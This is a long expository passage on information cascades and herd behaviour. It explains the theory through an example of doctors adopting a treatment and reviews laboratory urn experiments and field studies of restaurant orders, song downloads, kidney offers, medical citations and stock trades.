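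### Paying to read the evidence correctly

If a herd is wrong because people misinterpret the record, explaining the record might correct the herd without new trials. In the model by Fedyaeva and colleagues, each person draws a random cost of education and decides whether to pay it before getting her own signal. Education teaches her to interpret earlier choices correctly and, in some versions, also makes her signal more precise.

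A doctor pays for education if it costs less than the resulting gain in her chance of being right. If she sees ten adoptions in a cascade, a better interpretation alone gains her nothing, because the naive and correct readings both lead her to adopt. Education becomes valuable when the two readings support different choices. For example, if five bad results follow the ten adoptions, a naive doctor still gives the treatment a 0.986 chance of working, while the correct figure is 0.073. Education would lead her to reject the treatment, raising her chance of being right by 0.85.

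Fedyaeva and colleagues prove that if the gain from education stays above some fixed amount during a wrong cascade, someone will eventually pay for it and choose differently. Suppose a correct choice is worth 1, education costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and education always brings a gain of at least 0.2 and leads to the opposite choice. Then at least one doctor in ten pays, so the first dissent takes at most ten doctors on average. A subsidy of 0.2 would lower that maximum to five.

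Education may not work so well in practice, for two reasons. First, people in the model decide whether to pay for it based on its true gain, which depends on the correct reading of the record. A naive person doesn't know this reading, and she is likely to see least need for education when she is most confidently wrong. Second, the proof guarantees only that somebody will dissent. Naive doctors would count a single rejection after a hundred adoptions as one result against a hundred, and most would go on adopting. To change this, education would have to reach many of them, or they would have to give educated dissenters much more weight.

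### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

Members of rationalist internet forums have discussed a simpler way to avoid double counting by reporting two beliefs separately. A person's *impression* is what she would think based only on her own evidence and reasoning. Her *all-things-considered belief* also takes other people's opinions into account. She should normally act on her all-things-considered belief, but others can learn more from her impression.

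Carol, for example, sees two adoptions and gets a bad result. Her impression from that result alone is that the treatment has a 0.3 chance of working, but after taking the adoptions into account she puts the chance at 0.7 and adopts. If she reports only her adoption, Dan learns nothing from it. If she also reports her impression, he can combine it with what Ann's and Bob's choices revealed. He then starts from 0.7 instead of 0.845, so his own result can again affect his choice. As long as everyone reports an impression, the group keeps learning as it would with a public register, and each doctor still chooses what is best for her own patients.

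In theory, Dan could recover Carol's own impression from her exact all-things-considered belief. He would divide her odds of 7/3 by the 49/9 she inferred from Ann and Bob, which gives 3/7. But he can do this only if he knows whom she listened to and how much weight she gave them, and in ordinary conversation he rarely does. If Carol also reports her impression separately, he doesn't have to guess.

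*Aumann Agreement* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues for deferring to others, on the grounds that another person's rational belief is evidence about the world, just as a photograph or a reference book is. But a second print of the same photograph adds no new evidence, and people who report all-things-considered beliefs may similarly be relying on the same evidence as one another.

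Separate reports help only if people can tell what they would have thought on their own, which is hard after hearing a confident majority. Their impressions may also share a source, as when two doctors who have never discussed a treatment have both read the same review of it.

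## Laboratory tests of cascade theory

In an experiment, the researcher gives participants their private signals and can see when someone chooses against one, which can't be learned from a record of identical choices outside the laboratory.

### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the first experiment of this kind with 72 students in groups of six. Each group played 15 rounds, and in each round a random device selected one of two urns. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and guessing the urn, and everyone heard each guess. A correct guess paid $2.

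A ball indicates the correct urn two-thirds of the time. If the first two guesses match, the third student is in Carol's position and should make the same guess no matter which ball she draws.

Students usually followed a cascade once it began. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, later examined 45 rounds of the basic version. In 64 percent of the rounds, one urn got two more guesses than the other and every later student guessed it too. In another 27 percent, a cascade began but somebody broke it. About seven in ten cascades therefore lasted to the end of the round. Students guessed against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their ball contradicted it, and nearly 5 percent of the time when their ball agreed with it.

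At this precision, one cascade in five should be wrong even if everyone reasons correctly. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, used a very similar design with students and professional traders. Participants correctly overruled their own ball to join a cascade 245 times, and the cascade was on the wrong urn in 55 of those cases, or 22 percent.

These results don't show that people use Bayes' rule, because in the basic version anyone who counts the guesses for each urn gets the same answer. Anderson and Holt therefore ran a second version in which urn A held six *a* balls and one *b*, and urn B held five *a* balls and two *b*. A *b* ball doubles the odds of urn B, but an *a* ball multiplies the odds of urn A by only 1.2. Someone who knows of two *a* balls and one *b* should guess urn B, which has a probability of 0.58, although a count favours urn A.

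Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, picked out the 79 decisions in which counting and Bayes' rule gave different answers. Students followed Bayes' rule in only 39 of them, no better than tossing a coin. They followed it more often when it agreed with their own ball (21 of 30 cases) than when it required them to go against their own ball (18 of 49). Alevy and colleagues found almost the same split in their experiment. Where counting and Bayes' rule disagreed, people made the Bayesian choice 74 percent of the time if it matched their own ball and 31 percent of the time if it meant joining a cascade against it.

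### Cascades for the wrong reasons

Huck and Oechssler suspected that many choices fit the theory only by accident. A student who always follows her own ball will often make the same choice as someone using Bayes' rule. Researchers also don't know what participants believe about one another. A student who ignores two matching guesses may be reasoning badly, or she may think the first two students guessed carelessly.

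To remove this doubt, they put the problem in the final exam of a microeconomics course that had covered Bayes' rule. Each of 63 students answered one of three questions about imaginary predecessors and was told that all of them had decided rationally. A correct answer was worth about 5 percent of the course grade. Option A had a 49 percent chance of being right before any evidence was considered, so B was the better choice when the evidence was evenly balanced.

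| Earlier choices | Precision of their signals | Student's own signal | Rational choice | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | for A, precision 0.9 | B | 6 of 21 |
| A, A | 0.6 | for B, precision 0.65 | A | 7 of 21 |
| B, B, B, B | 0.6 | for A, precision 0.65 | A | 16 of 21 |

The last question produced by far the most correct answers, although it looks the hardest. A student has to realise that the second person would have chosen B whatever his signal, so the four choices reveal only one signal, which is weaker than her own. Students did well because this is the only question in which the rational choice matches their own signal. Following one's own signal explained 71 percent of all answers, and Bayes' rule explained 46 percent.

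The students also had to explain their choices for further marks. Nobody gave the correct reasoning for the first two questions, and only three of 21 did for the last. About 40 percent of all the students considered only their own signal or gave it far too much weight.

The exam is good evidence that people don't work through the theory's chain of inferences, even when they have studied the tools and have a reason to try. It is weaker evidence about how they behave when the rational choice is clearly better, because that choice had only a 51 percent chance of being right in the first question and 54 percent in the other two. The students also had no chance to practise, although practice may not have helped much. In Anderson and Holt's sessions without public draws, 84 of 108 decisions were correct in the first two rounds and 89 of 108 in the last two.

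### Longer lines

In a line of six people, a cascade has to last for only a few choices. Goeree and colleagues used lines of 20 and 40 students from two Californian universities, with signals that were correct with probability 5/9 or 6/9. Students earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. The researchers counted a cascade as starting when one urn led by two guesses and as broken when somebody guessed the other urn. The standard theory predicts a single cascade per line, which starts early and never breaks.

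| | 20 people, 5/9 | 40 people, 5/9 | 20 people, 6/9 | 40 people, 6/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 116 | 56 | 90 | 60 |
| Lines with one unbroken cascade | 5 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Average number of cascades per line | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Average length of a cascade | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Length predicted by the standard theory | 17.3 | 37.3 | 17.4 | 37.4 |

Only 25 of the 322 lines had an unbroken cascade. In all the others, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again. Anderson and Holt's cascades looked durable partly because their rounds were so short.

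In 84 percent of cascade breaks, the person had drawn a ball that contradicted the cascade, so a break was informative, and the next person usually treated it that way. If her own ball also contradicted the cascade, she tended to side with the person who had broken it. If her ball supported the cascade, she nearly always went back to it. About three quarters of the choices made straight after a break matched the chooser's own ball.

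As a result, cascades tended to shift towards the correct urn. The next cascade was wrong less than 6 percent of the time after a correct one broke, but correct more than 21 percent of the time after a wrong one broke. Goeree and colleagues call this self-correction, but it was slow. Most wrong cascades that broke were followed by another cascade on the same wrong urn, and in two lines everyone guessed wrong.

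Cascades may be more stable in general than Goeree and colleagues' results suggest. Hung and Plott ran lines of ten people in an earlier experiment with precision 6/9, and by Goeree and colleagues' count, 62 percent of those lines held an unbroken cascade. In the first ten places of Goeree and colleagues' own lines with the same precision, the figure was only 31 to 42 percent. The instability they found also depends heavily on weak signals. In one additional session with a precision of 3/4 and 20 people in each line, 28 of 30 lines held an unbroken cascade, much as the standard theory predicts.

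### How mistakes keep choices informative

To explain these patterns, Goeree and colleagues used *quantal response equilibrium*, a theory developed by McKelvey and Palfrey. People in it make mistakes, but they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones, and everyone allows for the mistakes that others make. In the version used here, a person who gives a treatment a probability b of working adopts it with probability

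1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2b)))

if a correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The number λ measures how closely people respond to what is at stake. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and as λ grows they approach perfect rationality. Goeree and colleagues estimated it at about 6 from all their data.

Suppose the public belief is 0.845 when Carol decides. A good result raises her own belief to 0.927, which would make rejecting the treatment a serious mistake, while a bad result lowers it to 0.7, which would make rejecting a less serious one. At the estimated λ, she rejects 0.5 percent of the time after a good result and 8 percent of the time after a bad one. Overall, she rejects about 2.8 percent of the time if the treatment works and 5.7 percent of the time if it doesn't.

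Dan therefore learns something from her choice in either case. A rejection lowers the public belief from 0.845 to about 0.72, and an adoption raises it to 0.849. In the standard model, her adoption would leave it unchanged. The difference arises because she is less likely to make a mistake when she expects to lose more by it. If she instead ticked the wrong box 5 percent of the time whatever her result, a rejection would be equally likely whether or not the treatment worked, and Dan would learn nothing from it. The doctors who deliberately follow their own results in the model of Peres and colleagues have a similar effect, but here nobody intends to help anyone.

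Goeree and colleagues proved that under this theory the public belief always approaches the truth. Every choice is informative until the belief reaches certainty, so the belief can't settle before then. In the long run people would still make occasional mistakes, but they would choose correctly about 99 percent of the time. The belief can approach the truth very slowly, however. Starting from 0.845, it would take more than twenty further adoptions in a row to double the odds that the treatment works.

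The theory can also justify some refusals to follow. Alevy and colleagues estimated how often the first two people in their basic version made mistakes. If two guesses match and the third person's ball contradicts them, the first two are right with probability 2/3 when nobody errs. After allowing for the actual errors, the probability was 0.59 among students and only 0.51 among traders. Traders who guessed third followed their own ball more often than students did, but the earlier guesses were so unreliable that the traders had almost nothing to gain by following them.

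### The weight people give their own signals

Quantal response alone doesn't fully explain how people behaved in the long lines. It predicts that people with evenly balanced evidence will choose at random, but about 85 percent of them followed their own ball. Goeree and colleagues therefore changed the model so that people could count their own signal as α signals. The best estimate of α was 2.46, with estimates ranging from 1.67 to 2.97 across the four kinds of line. In Anderson and Holt's data, the estimate was 1.51.

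They also tested two other explanations: that people overestimate how many mistakes others make, and that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Mistaken beliefs about others improved the fit only slightly, and once the model included overweighting, people's estimates of others' mistakes were close to correct. Differences in reasoning improved the fit nearly as much as overweighting did. The best-fitting model included both overweighting and differences in reasoning, and its estimate of α was 1.81.

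Overweighting their own results can help the doctors. If Carol counts a bad result 2.46 times, it divides her odds that the treatment works by about 8 instead of 7/3. After two adoptions and a bad result, she puts the probability that it works at 0.4 and rejects it, although the evidence supports 0.7, so her choice still reveals her result. If all doctors did the same and everyone knew it, a cascade would need a lead of three instead of two, and it would be correct 92.7 percent of the time instead of 84.5 percent.

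Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, measured the bias by pooling nearly 30,000 decisions from 13 experiments. The analysis compared participants' choices with what actually paid, rather than assuming that everyone reasons correctly. Weizsäcker calculated how often a participant's private signal was wrong for each combination of that signal and earlier choices. Someone who wants to be right should overrule her signal whenever it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against it were higher than 2 to 1. When it paid to follow others, participants earned little more than they would have by choosing at random.

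Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to how this method estimated payoffs. Participants know what the urns contain, so they should judge their signals by the true precision. Weizsäcker's estimates instead depended on how often signals happened to be right in the data, which was a noisy measure because many situations came up only a few times. In four of the experimental treatments, the estimates even implied that the first person in line should go against her own signal, which can never be right when it is her only evidence. Because of this noise, when some participants correctly follow their own signals but those signals happen to be wrong, the method mistakenly records a failure to follow others.

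They demonstrated the problem by simulating players who understood their situation perfectly but made occasional quantal response errors. In one simulation, these players chose the better option 88 percent of the time when they should have overruled their own signals. Weizsäcker's method gave an estimate of 61 percent, wrongly making the players seem biased towards their own signals.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then used the true precisions and estimated only how people choose, with a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions. The estimated bias shrank but did not disappear. By this estimate, the average participant overruled her signal once the probability that it was wrong reached 0.61, compared with 0.68 under the original method. Participants followed others 60 percent of the time when they should have, compared with 44 percent under the original method, and followed their own signal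 92 percent of the time when that was the right choice.

They also found that participants earned 87 percent of the best possible payoff when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have relied on their own information. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if the better choice is right 70 percent of the time, someone who tosses a coin already earns 71 percent of the best possible payoff. But the figures do show that people mostly don't follow the crowd when doing so would gain them little.

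The remaining bias may not be a fixed feature of how people learn. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that the tendency to favour one's own signal nearly vanished in another of their experiments, which had almost 20,000 decisions in a single design.

### Telling a cascade from a herd

Even in a laboratory, a string of identical guesses may be a herd but not a cascade, because choices alone don't show what people would have guessed with different signals.

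To distinguish cascades from herds, Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited participants' beliefs as well as their choices, using continuous signals and only two actions. Suppose, for example, that each doctor's signal is a score from 0 to 1, and she must commit to a cutoff before seeing it. A doctor who commits to adopting the treatment at any score is in a cascade. One who commits to adopting it at any score above 0.05 will almost certainly adopt it too, but she is only part of a herd, because a low enough score would make her dissent. The urn experiments can't separate the two in this way because each person has just two possible signals. Çelen and Kariv also allowed for errors in earlier decisions when they estimated how participants had reasoned.

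### Professional traders

Most participants in these experiments were students, who may have little practice judging what other people know. Alevy and colleagues therefore recruited 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and compared them with 54 students. The traders earned $4 for each correct guess and the students $1. In some sessions, they instead lost the same amounts for each wrong guess. The two groups made 1,647 decisions in total.

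The traders followed Bayes' rule in 75 percent of their decisions, and the students in 81 percent. When joining a cascade meant going against the ball they had drawn, traders joined 49 percent of the time and students 61 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. The two groups guessed correctly about equally often.

In the version with unequal urns, traders were better at avoiding bad cascades. When they followed a cascade against the evidence of their own ball, the cascade was wrong 12 percent of the time (8 of 66 cases), compared with 25 percent for students (25 of 99). Alevy and colleagues traced this to how traders judged their predecessors. A trader was more likely to join a cascade if the people ahead of her, including the least reliable of them, had made sound choices in earlier rounds, while students did not respond in this way. The traders also improved with practice.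 Between the first three rounds and the last three, the rate at which they joined wrong cascades fell from 13 to 2 percent, and the rate for correct cascades rose from 24 to 46 percent.

The standard model has no role for this skill, because it assumes that everyone is equally rational and knows that the others are too. In a real profession, where some colleagues are careful and others aren't, the skill could matter more than correct arithmetic. Work habits also seem to matter. In a smaller group of 28 traders who answered a survey, those who closed their positions every day were much more likely to join cascades than those who held them overnight.

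### When people guess again and again

In all the experiments above, each person guesses once per round. But in *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) studied groups that keep receiving data, as in the model behind rational groupthink. Their 606 participants tried to identify the majority colour in an urn, where six of the ten balls were that colour. In each game, everyone guessed the colour 20 times and drew a new ball after each guess. Most participants were in groups of eight. Some saw only their own balls, some also saw the others' guesses, some saw everyone's balls, and some saw everyone's balls and guesses.

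In principle, sharing balls makes guesses much more accurate. By the last guess, a person who goes by the majority of her own 19 balls is right about 81 percent of the time, while one who can count all 152 balls the group has drawn is right more than 99 percent of the time.

Participants who saw only their own balls did significantly worse than those who also saw other people's guesses. But when people couldn't see one another's balls, groups of eight did no better than groups of four, much as Harel and colleagues' theory predicts for the long run. Larger groups did better when participants could see all the balls and guesses.

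Of the two groups who saw everyone's balls, the one that could also see others' guesses chose correctly more often. This result is more surprising, because all the evidence was already public and the guesses added no information about the urn. Rational people would have ignored them, and people who double-count evidence should have done worse with them. Participants relied on others mainly when the two colours had come up almost equally often and it was hard to tell which was ahead. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people used others' guesses to check their own reading of the data, and both high and low scorers on a short IQ test benefited.

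Some of this comparison is between online and laboratory sessions, because the pandemic interrupted the study. However, the researchers ran the version with balls and guesses in both settings and got very similar results. The finding points to a benefit of imitation that cascade models leave out. Those models assume that everyone processes evidence perfectly, so a colleague's choice is useful only for what it reveals about her signal. If people make mistakes in processing evidence, seeing what others concluded from the same facts can also be useful.

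Other experiments show that seeing other people's choices doesn't always help. According to Agranov and colleagues, Evdokimov and Garfagnini found in 2020 that pairs of people guessed about equally well whether or not they could see each other's guesses. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found in a 2018 experiment that social learning could do harm. In their experiment, four people chose at a time, after seeing what the earlier groups had chosen.

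This arrangement makes naive inference especially damaging. Suppose four doctors announce their exact beliefs each month. Each doctor in the second month bases her belief on the four results from the first month and one of her own. If a doctor in the third month adds up the log-odds from the second month, she counts each first-month result four times. To correct this, she must subtract the first month's log-odds three times, which moves her belief away from what those doctors said. Participants rarely corrected for repeated evidence. On average, they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else and using only their own signals. When people chose one at a time, they did not need to make this correction.

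### Which predictions hold

The size of people's bias towards their own signals helps explain why some experiments produced stable cascades and others did not. After two matching choices, a person with a contrary signal of precision p faces odds of p/(1 − p) to 1 that her signal is wrong. The odds are 1.25 to 1 at a precision of 5/9, 2 to 1 at 6/9 and 3 to 1 at 3/4. If most people need odds of somewhere between 1.6 and 2 to 1 before they overrule their own signals, cascades should hardly ever hold at 5/9, sometimes hold at 6/9 and usually hold at 3/4. Goeree and colleagues found the same order, although they ran only one session at 3/4. Doctors with results of precision 0.7 would face odds of 2.33 to 1, or less if their predecessors sometimes made mistakes, so they would probably form cascades and break them fairly often.

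Laboratory experiments therefore support the theory's central mechanism. People set aside their own evidence to follow others, their choices then reveal much less about what they know, and some groups settle on the wrong answer as a result. The theory also predicts that learning stops completely after a few choices, but this fails when private evidence has low precision, because some people keep dissenting and their choices carry information. The assumption that everyone reasons through the whole chain of earlier choices has the least support, as the exam answers and the four-at-a-time experiment show.

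These tests also give the theory unusually favourable conditions. Participants know exactly how precise everyone's signals are, which earlier choices each person saw, and that one of two answers is right. Doctors rarely know such things when deciding whether to follow their colleagues, so they may find it harder to judge when following is worthwhile.

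## Evidence of cascades outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, a researcher can usually see what people chose but not what they privately knew. Suppose every hospital in a country uses the same treatment. The doctors may be in a cascade, but they may instead have read the same convincing trial, or their hospitals may all buy from one supplier. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest the rise and fall of surgical fashions as a possible example of a cascade.

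### Rival explanations

Behaviour can also converge because people benefit directly from matching others, protect their reputations or like to conform, and economists have modelled all three. People who see the same evidence can make the same choice without influencing one another. A popular option may also attract people just because its popularity makes them notice it. Each of these explanations makes a prediction that the cascade model does not.

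| Why people act alike | What would separate it from a cascade |
|---|---|
| They share the same evidence | They make the same choice even when they can't see one another's choices |
| They gain from matching others | They keep matching even when everyone knows that another option would be better if all switched |
| They fear for their reputations | They depart from the majority when nobody can trace the choice to them |
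| They like to conform | They follow others even when they already know the options well |
| They notice what others chose | Naming an option raises demand as much as saying that it is popular |
| They learn from others but still use their own signals | Those with strong enough contrary evidence dissent |

The most direct test would compare what a doctor does after a bad result with a treatment when she can see her colleagues' choices and when she can't. In an adoption cascade, she adopts the treatment if she sees their choices and rejects it if she doesn't. The comparison is needed because a doctor who had read a large favourable trial would also adopt the treatment despite her own bad result.

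Researchers rarely know what people's private signals were. These signals are often impressions that nobody writes down, such as a surgeon's view of a scan. A researcher would also have to record them before people saw what others had done, because afterwards people may not know what they would have thought alone.

### Changing what people can see

Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by deciding at random who sees other people's choices. Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), in *Observational Learning*, did this in a Beijing restaurant chain with about 60 hot dishes on its menu. In five restaurants, some tables had a plaque listing the restaurant's five bestselling dishes from the previous week. In four others, some tables had a plaque listing five "sample dishes", which included the three bestsellers but didn't identify them as popular. The remaining tables had no plaque. The researchers analysed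 12,895 bills from the week before the plaques appeared and the eight days after.

Without a plaque, a top-five dish appeared on about 16 percent of bills. Plaques telling diners that the dish was popular raised this by two or three percentage points, a relative increase of 13 to 20 percent in the published estimates. Plaques that only named dishes changed it by less than one point, too little to distinguish from chance, so attention doesn't explain the result. Shared evidence doesn't explain it either, because the tables with plaques were chosen at random.

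Cai and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that diners felt little pressure to conform to the choices of strangers who had eaten there the week before. Some of their results fit this assumption. The plaque had a slightly smaller effect on regular customers, who had less to learn from it. Diners who saw the popularity ranking were eight or nine percentage points more likely to call themselves very satisfied, while those who saw the sample dishes were not significantly more satisfied. The ranking may have led diners to better dishes or just made choosing easier.

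Two other studies of food choices used differences in experience to separate learning from conformity. *A Field Study of Social Learning* examined how queues affected the choice between two neighbouring fast-food restaurants near a university. The researchers observed customers at the start of the academic year, when many were new, and again in the middle of the year. The longer queue should attract people less as they gain experience if they use it to judge the food, but not if they simply want to conform. The results were consistent with social learning. Bookwala, Gallemore and Gómez-Miñambres (2022), in *The influence of food recommendations*, found that calling a food the most popular raised demand, but only among people from outside the region. Their other recommendations had no significant effect.

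The restaurant experiment is good evidence of social learning but doesn't show a cascade. For any given dish on the ranking, about four in five tables that saw the ranking still didn't order it. Diners evidently combined the information with their own tastes, so their orders still revealed something about those tastes.

Cascade theory also predicts that early chance events can send similar groups in different directions. Testing this requires several histories of the same situation, but researchers can usually observe only one. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others entered one of eight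 separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. Which songs became popular also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs, judged by their downloads in the independent group, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

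Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. This made popularity more visible but also put popular songs at the top, where people might choose them just because they saw them first. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers displayed the songs' popularity in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

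These experiments show that other people's choices influence demand and that early choices have lasting effects, but not why. A listener might treat downloads as evidence of quality, or might want to know the songs that everyone else knows. There was also no correct choice, since people may like different music, and anyone could listen to a song before deciding. Salganik and colleagues describe the collective behaviour as "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" information cascades.

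### Refusals passed down a waiting list

In the United States, the allocation system offers a dead donor's kidney to compatible patients one at a time, in an order that depends mostly on how long they have waited. A patient who gets an offer knows that everyone ahead of her has refused the kidney, but confidentiality keeps her from finding out why. This resembles the line of doctors, except that patients can be influenced only by refusals, because the first acceptance ends the process.

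In *The Sound of Silence* (2010), Juanjuan Zhang analysed 9,384 such offers from a large organ procurement organisation in Texas. Patients accepted 2.9 percent of them, and the average kidney went to the 34th patient in the queue. Each earlier refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by about 1.4 percent, after allowing for factors such as tissue match, the donor's age and how long the kidney had been in cold storage. At that rate, thirty refusals would lower the odds by about a third.

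This pattern could also arise without any learning. If doctors can see a flaw in a kidney that the researcher's data doesn't record, many patients will refuse that kidney, and the next patient will probably refuse it too. Zhang describes a similar problem in a famous 1966 study, which attributed the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline to social contagion. A 2001 reanalysis attributed it to marketing instead.

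Kidneys from the same donor offer a partial check because their recorded medical details are identical. In 58 such pairs, the 30th patient on average accepted one kidney and the 45th accepted the other. Zhang treats this gap as early evidence of learning, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the kidney accepted sooner in each pair always goes in the first group. Even without learning, the gap would average about 34 places if each patient independently had a 2.9 percent chance of accepting.

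The main evidence comes from a statistical model of the patients' decisions. In the model, each patient gets a private signal about the kidney, such as her doctor's opinion, and infers from each earlier refusal that the previous patient's signal was probably not very good. She also considers her chance of getting a better offer later. This model fitted the data better than four alternatives, including one in which all patients knew something about the kidney that was missing from the data. The comparison depends on assumptions about how quality and signals are distributed, because nobody recorded the signals.

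The estimates also show that some refusals are more informative than others. About 11 percent of patients at the front of the queue have a perfect tissue match, compared with 0.35 percent of all patients, so a refusal from the front suggests that the kidney is poor. The patients just behind them can usually wait for an ideal offer, so their refusals reveal little about the kidney.

Zhang then used the estimated model to simulate what patients would do with different information, and compared their decisions with those they would make if they knew each kidney's true quality.

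| Information patients use | Correct decisions | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own signal | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| Their own signal and earlier refusals | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Their own signal and all earlier patients' signals | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Patients who learn from earlier refusals turn down many good kidneys, but they also avoid more bad ones, so they still do better than patients who ignore those refusals. They would do much better if they knew what earlier patients had known.

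If the model is roughly right, this is evidence of social learning, but not of a cascade. Each kidney in the sample was eventually accepted by someone, so patients late in the queue were still willing to go against the refusals. The model also assumes normally distributed signals, which are unbounded, so no patient in it can be in a cascade. The kidneys that nobody accepted would be a better place to look for a wrong herd. They make up more than 10 percent of the national supply from dead donors, but the sample doesn't include them.

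### A claim that spread through citations

Scientists also learn from one another when they cite earlier papers instead of checking a claim themselves. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced how medical papers cited the claim that beta amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. The study covered 242 papers and the 675 citations they used to discuss the claim.

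Ten of these papers were central to the dispute because they reported original data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the rest. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the citations to the ten.

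Supportive citations of the claim grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Much of the growth came from citations of reviews, which contained no new data. Of all the chains of citations from paper to paper, 95 percent pass through four reviews by the same research group. Some statements also became more certain as they spread. One paper suggested that the protein might appear early in the disease, and later papers cited it as having shown this.

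Greenberg concluded that the belief was "possibly an information cascade". The network shows how repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. Hundreds of statements rested on data from one laboratory, so a reader who counted each paper as separate evidence would be making the mistake of naive inference. But a citation record doesn't show what evidence the researchers had of their own or how they weighed it, so it can't show that they were in a cascade.

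Other explanations fit at least as well. Many authors may not have known about the contrary data, because no review mentioned them. Greenberg also points out that repeating an accepted hypothesis makes it easier to publish and win grants. Eight of nine successful grant proposals he obtained contained similar distortions. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had published two of the six critical ones. It never again cited one of the two, although it cited other data papers on the subject 104 times. A cascade among well-informed people should be fragile, but this belief survived six published papers of contrary data. The study therefore shows influence, and probably some social learning, but it gives little reason to think that rational authors were setting aside their own evidence.

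Greenberg did not test the claim experimentally. In a simulation where supportive papers also cited the contrary data, both sides had about equal authority in the citation network, so the existing evidence supported much more doubt than the literature expressed.

### Prices that respond to every trade

Traders watch one another closely, but financial markets lack a condition that a cascade among doctors depends on. The cost of adopting has to stay the same while the public belief rises, and in a market the price rises along with the belief.

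Researchers who study markets usually use "herding" to mean following earlier trades against one's own signal, which is narrower than acting alike. In the earlier example, a dealer kept a security's price equal to the public belief, so a trader with a bad result would sell even when a doctor with the same result would still adopt. Each trade therefore revealed the trader's result. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that such price changes prevent herding when traders have private information only about how some news affects the asset's value.

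Herding can return if the dealer doesn't know whether there has been any news. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of news. Without news, the security is worth 0.5, and everyone buys or sells at random. With news, it is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. Half of the traders then know there has been news and have a signal about whether it is good, which is right 70 percent of the time. The other half still buy or sell at random.

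Now suppose the first three trades are all purchases. The dealer still sees a 78 percent chance that there has been no news, so the price rises only to about 0.56. An informed trader knows there has been news, and the three purchases alone would make her 77 percent sure that it is good. Even if her own signal is bad, she values the security at 0.59, which is above the dealer's asking price of 0.58, so she buys despite her signal.

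The herd in this example is short. Her purchase makes the dealer think news is more likely, so the asking price rises to about 0.61 and the next trader with a bad signal doesn't buy. This kind of herding needn't distort prices, because the dealer knows that purchases made during it provide little evidence about whether the news is good. Avery and Zemsky found that herding can cause serious mispricing in the short run if people are also unsure how well informed the traders are.

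Herding is difficult to measure in a real market. Several studies have found that fund managers buy and sell the same shares more often than chance would predict, but they may all be reacting to the same announcement. In *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2014) tried to identify herding from the order of trades. They fitted a model like the one in the example to 1995 trades in one American company, Ashland Inc.

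The order of trades matters because someone who sells on a day of good news may need cash, have a wrong signal, or be following earlier sales. An older model assumed that informed traders always know whether the news is good or bad, so all sales on such a day had to come from people trading for reasons unrelated to the news. Only the total numbers of purchases and sales mattered in that model. The Ashland data were inconsistent with its assumption. Cipriani and Guarino estimated that informed traders' signals were wrong about 40 percent of the time, which makes it worthwhile to follow others more often.

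On days with news, an average of 2 percent of informed traders bought against their own signals, and 4 percent sold against them. On 7 percent of news days, more than 10 percent of informed traders bought against their signals, and on 11 percent of news days, more than 10 percent sold against them. This herding moved the price away from what it would otherwise have been by an average of 4 percent of the stock's expected value.

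Nobody observed a trader ignoring a signal, so these figures are estimates of how often traders must have herded if the model is correct. If uninformed traders tend to follow recent trades for other reasons, a simple version of the model could misclassify this as herding. In an online appendix, Cipriani and Guarino therefore allow for patterns over time in uninformed traders' behavior, and they also give estimates for several other stocks. Even at face value, the results suggest that most informed traders act on their own signals most of the time, as the theory of adjusting prices predicts.

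Prices in real markets may still fail to reflect private information for reasons this model leaves out. *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2011) reports that prices in laboratory markets got stuck at arbitrary levels unless half the traders received each new signal.

### What a field test could establish

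None of these studies observed people all making the same choice despite having evidence against it. The music experiment came closest to recording private signals, because participants rated each song before deciding whether to download it. But participants in the eight worlds had already seen the download counts, which may have affected their ratings.

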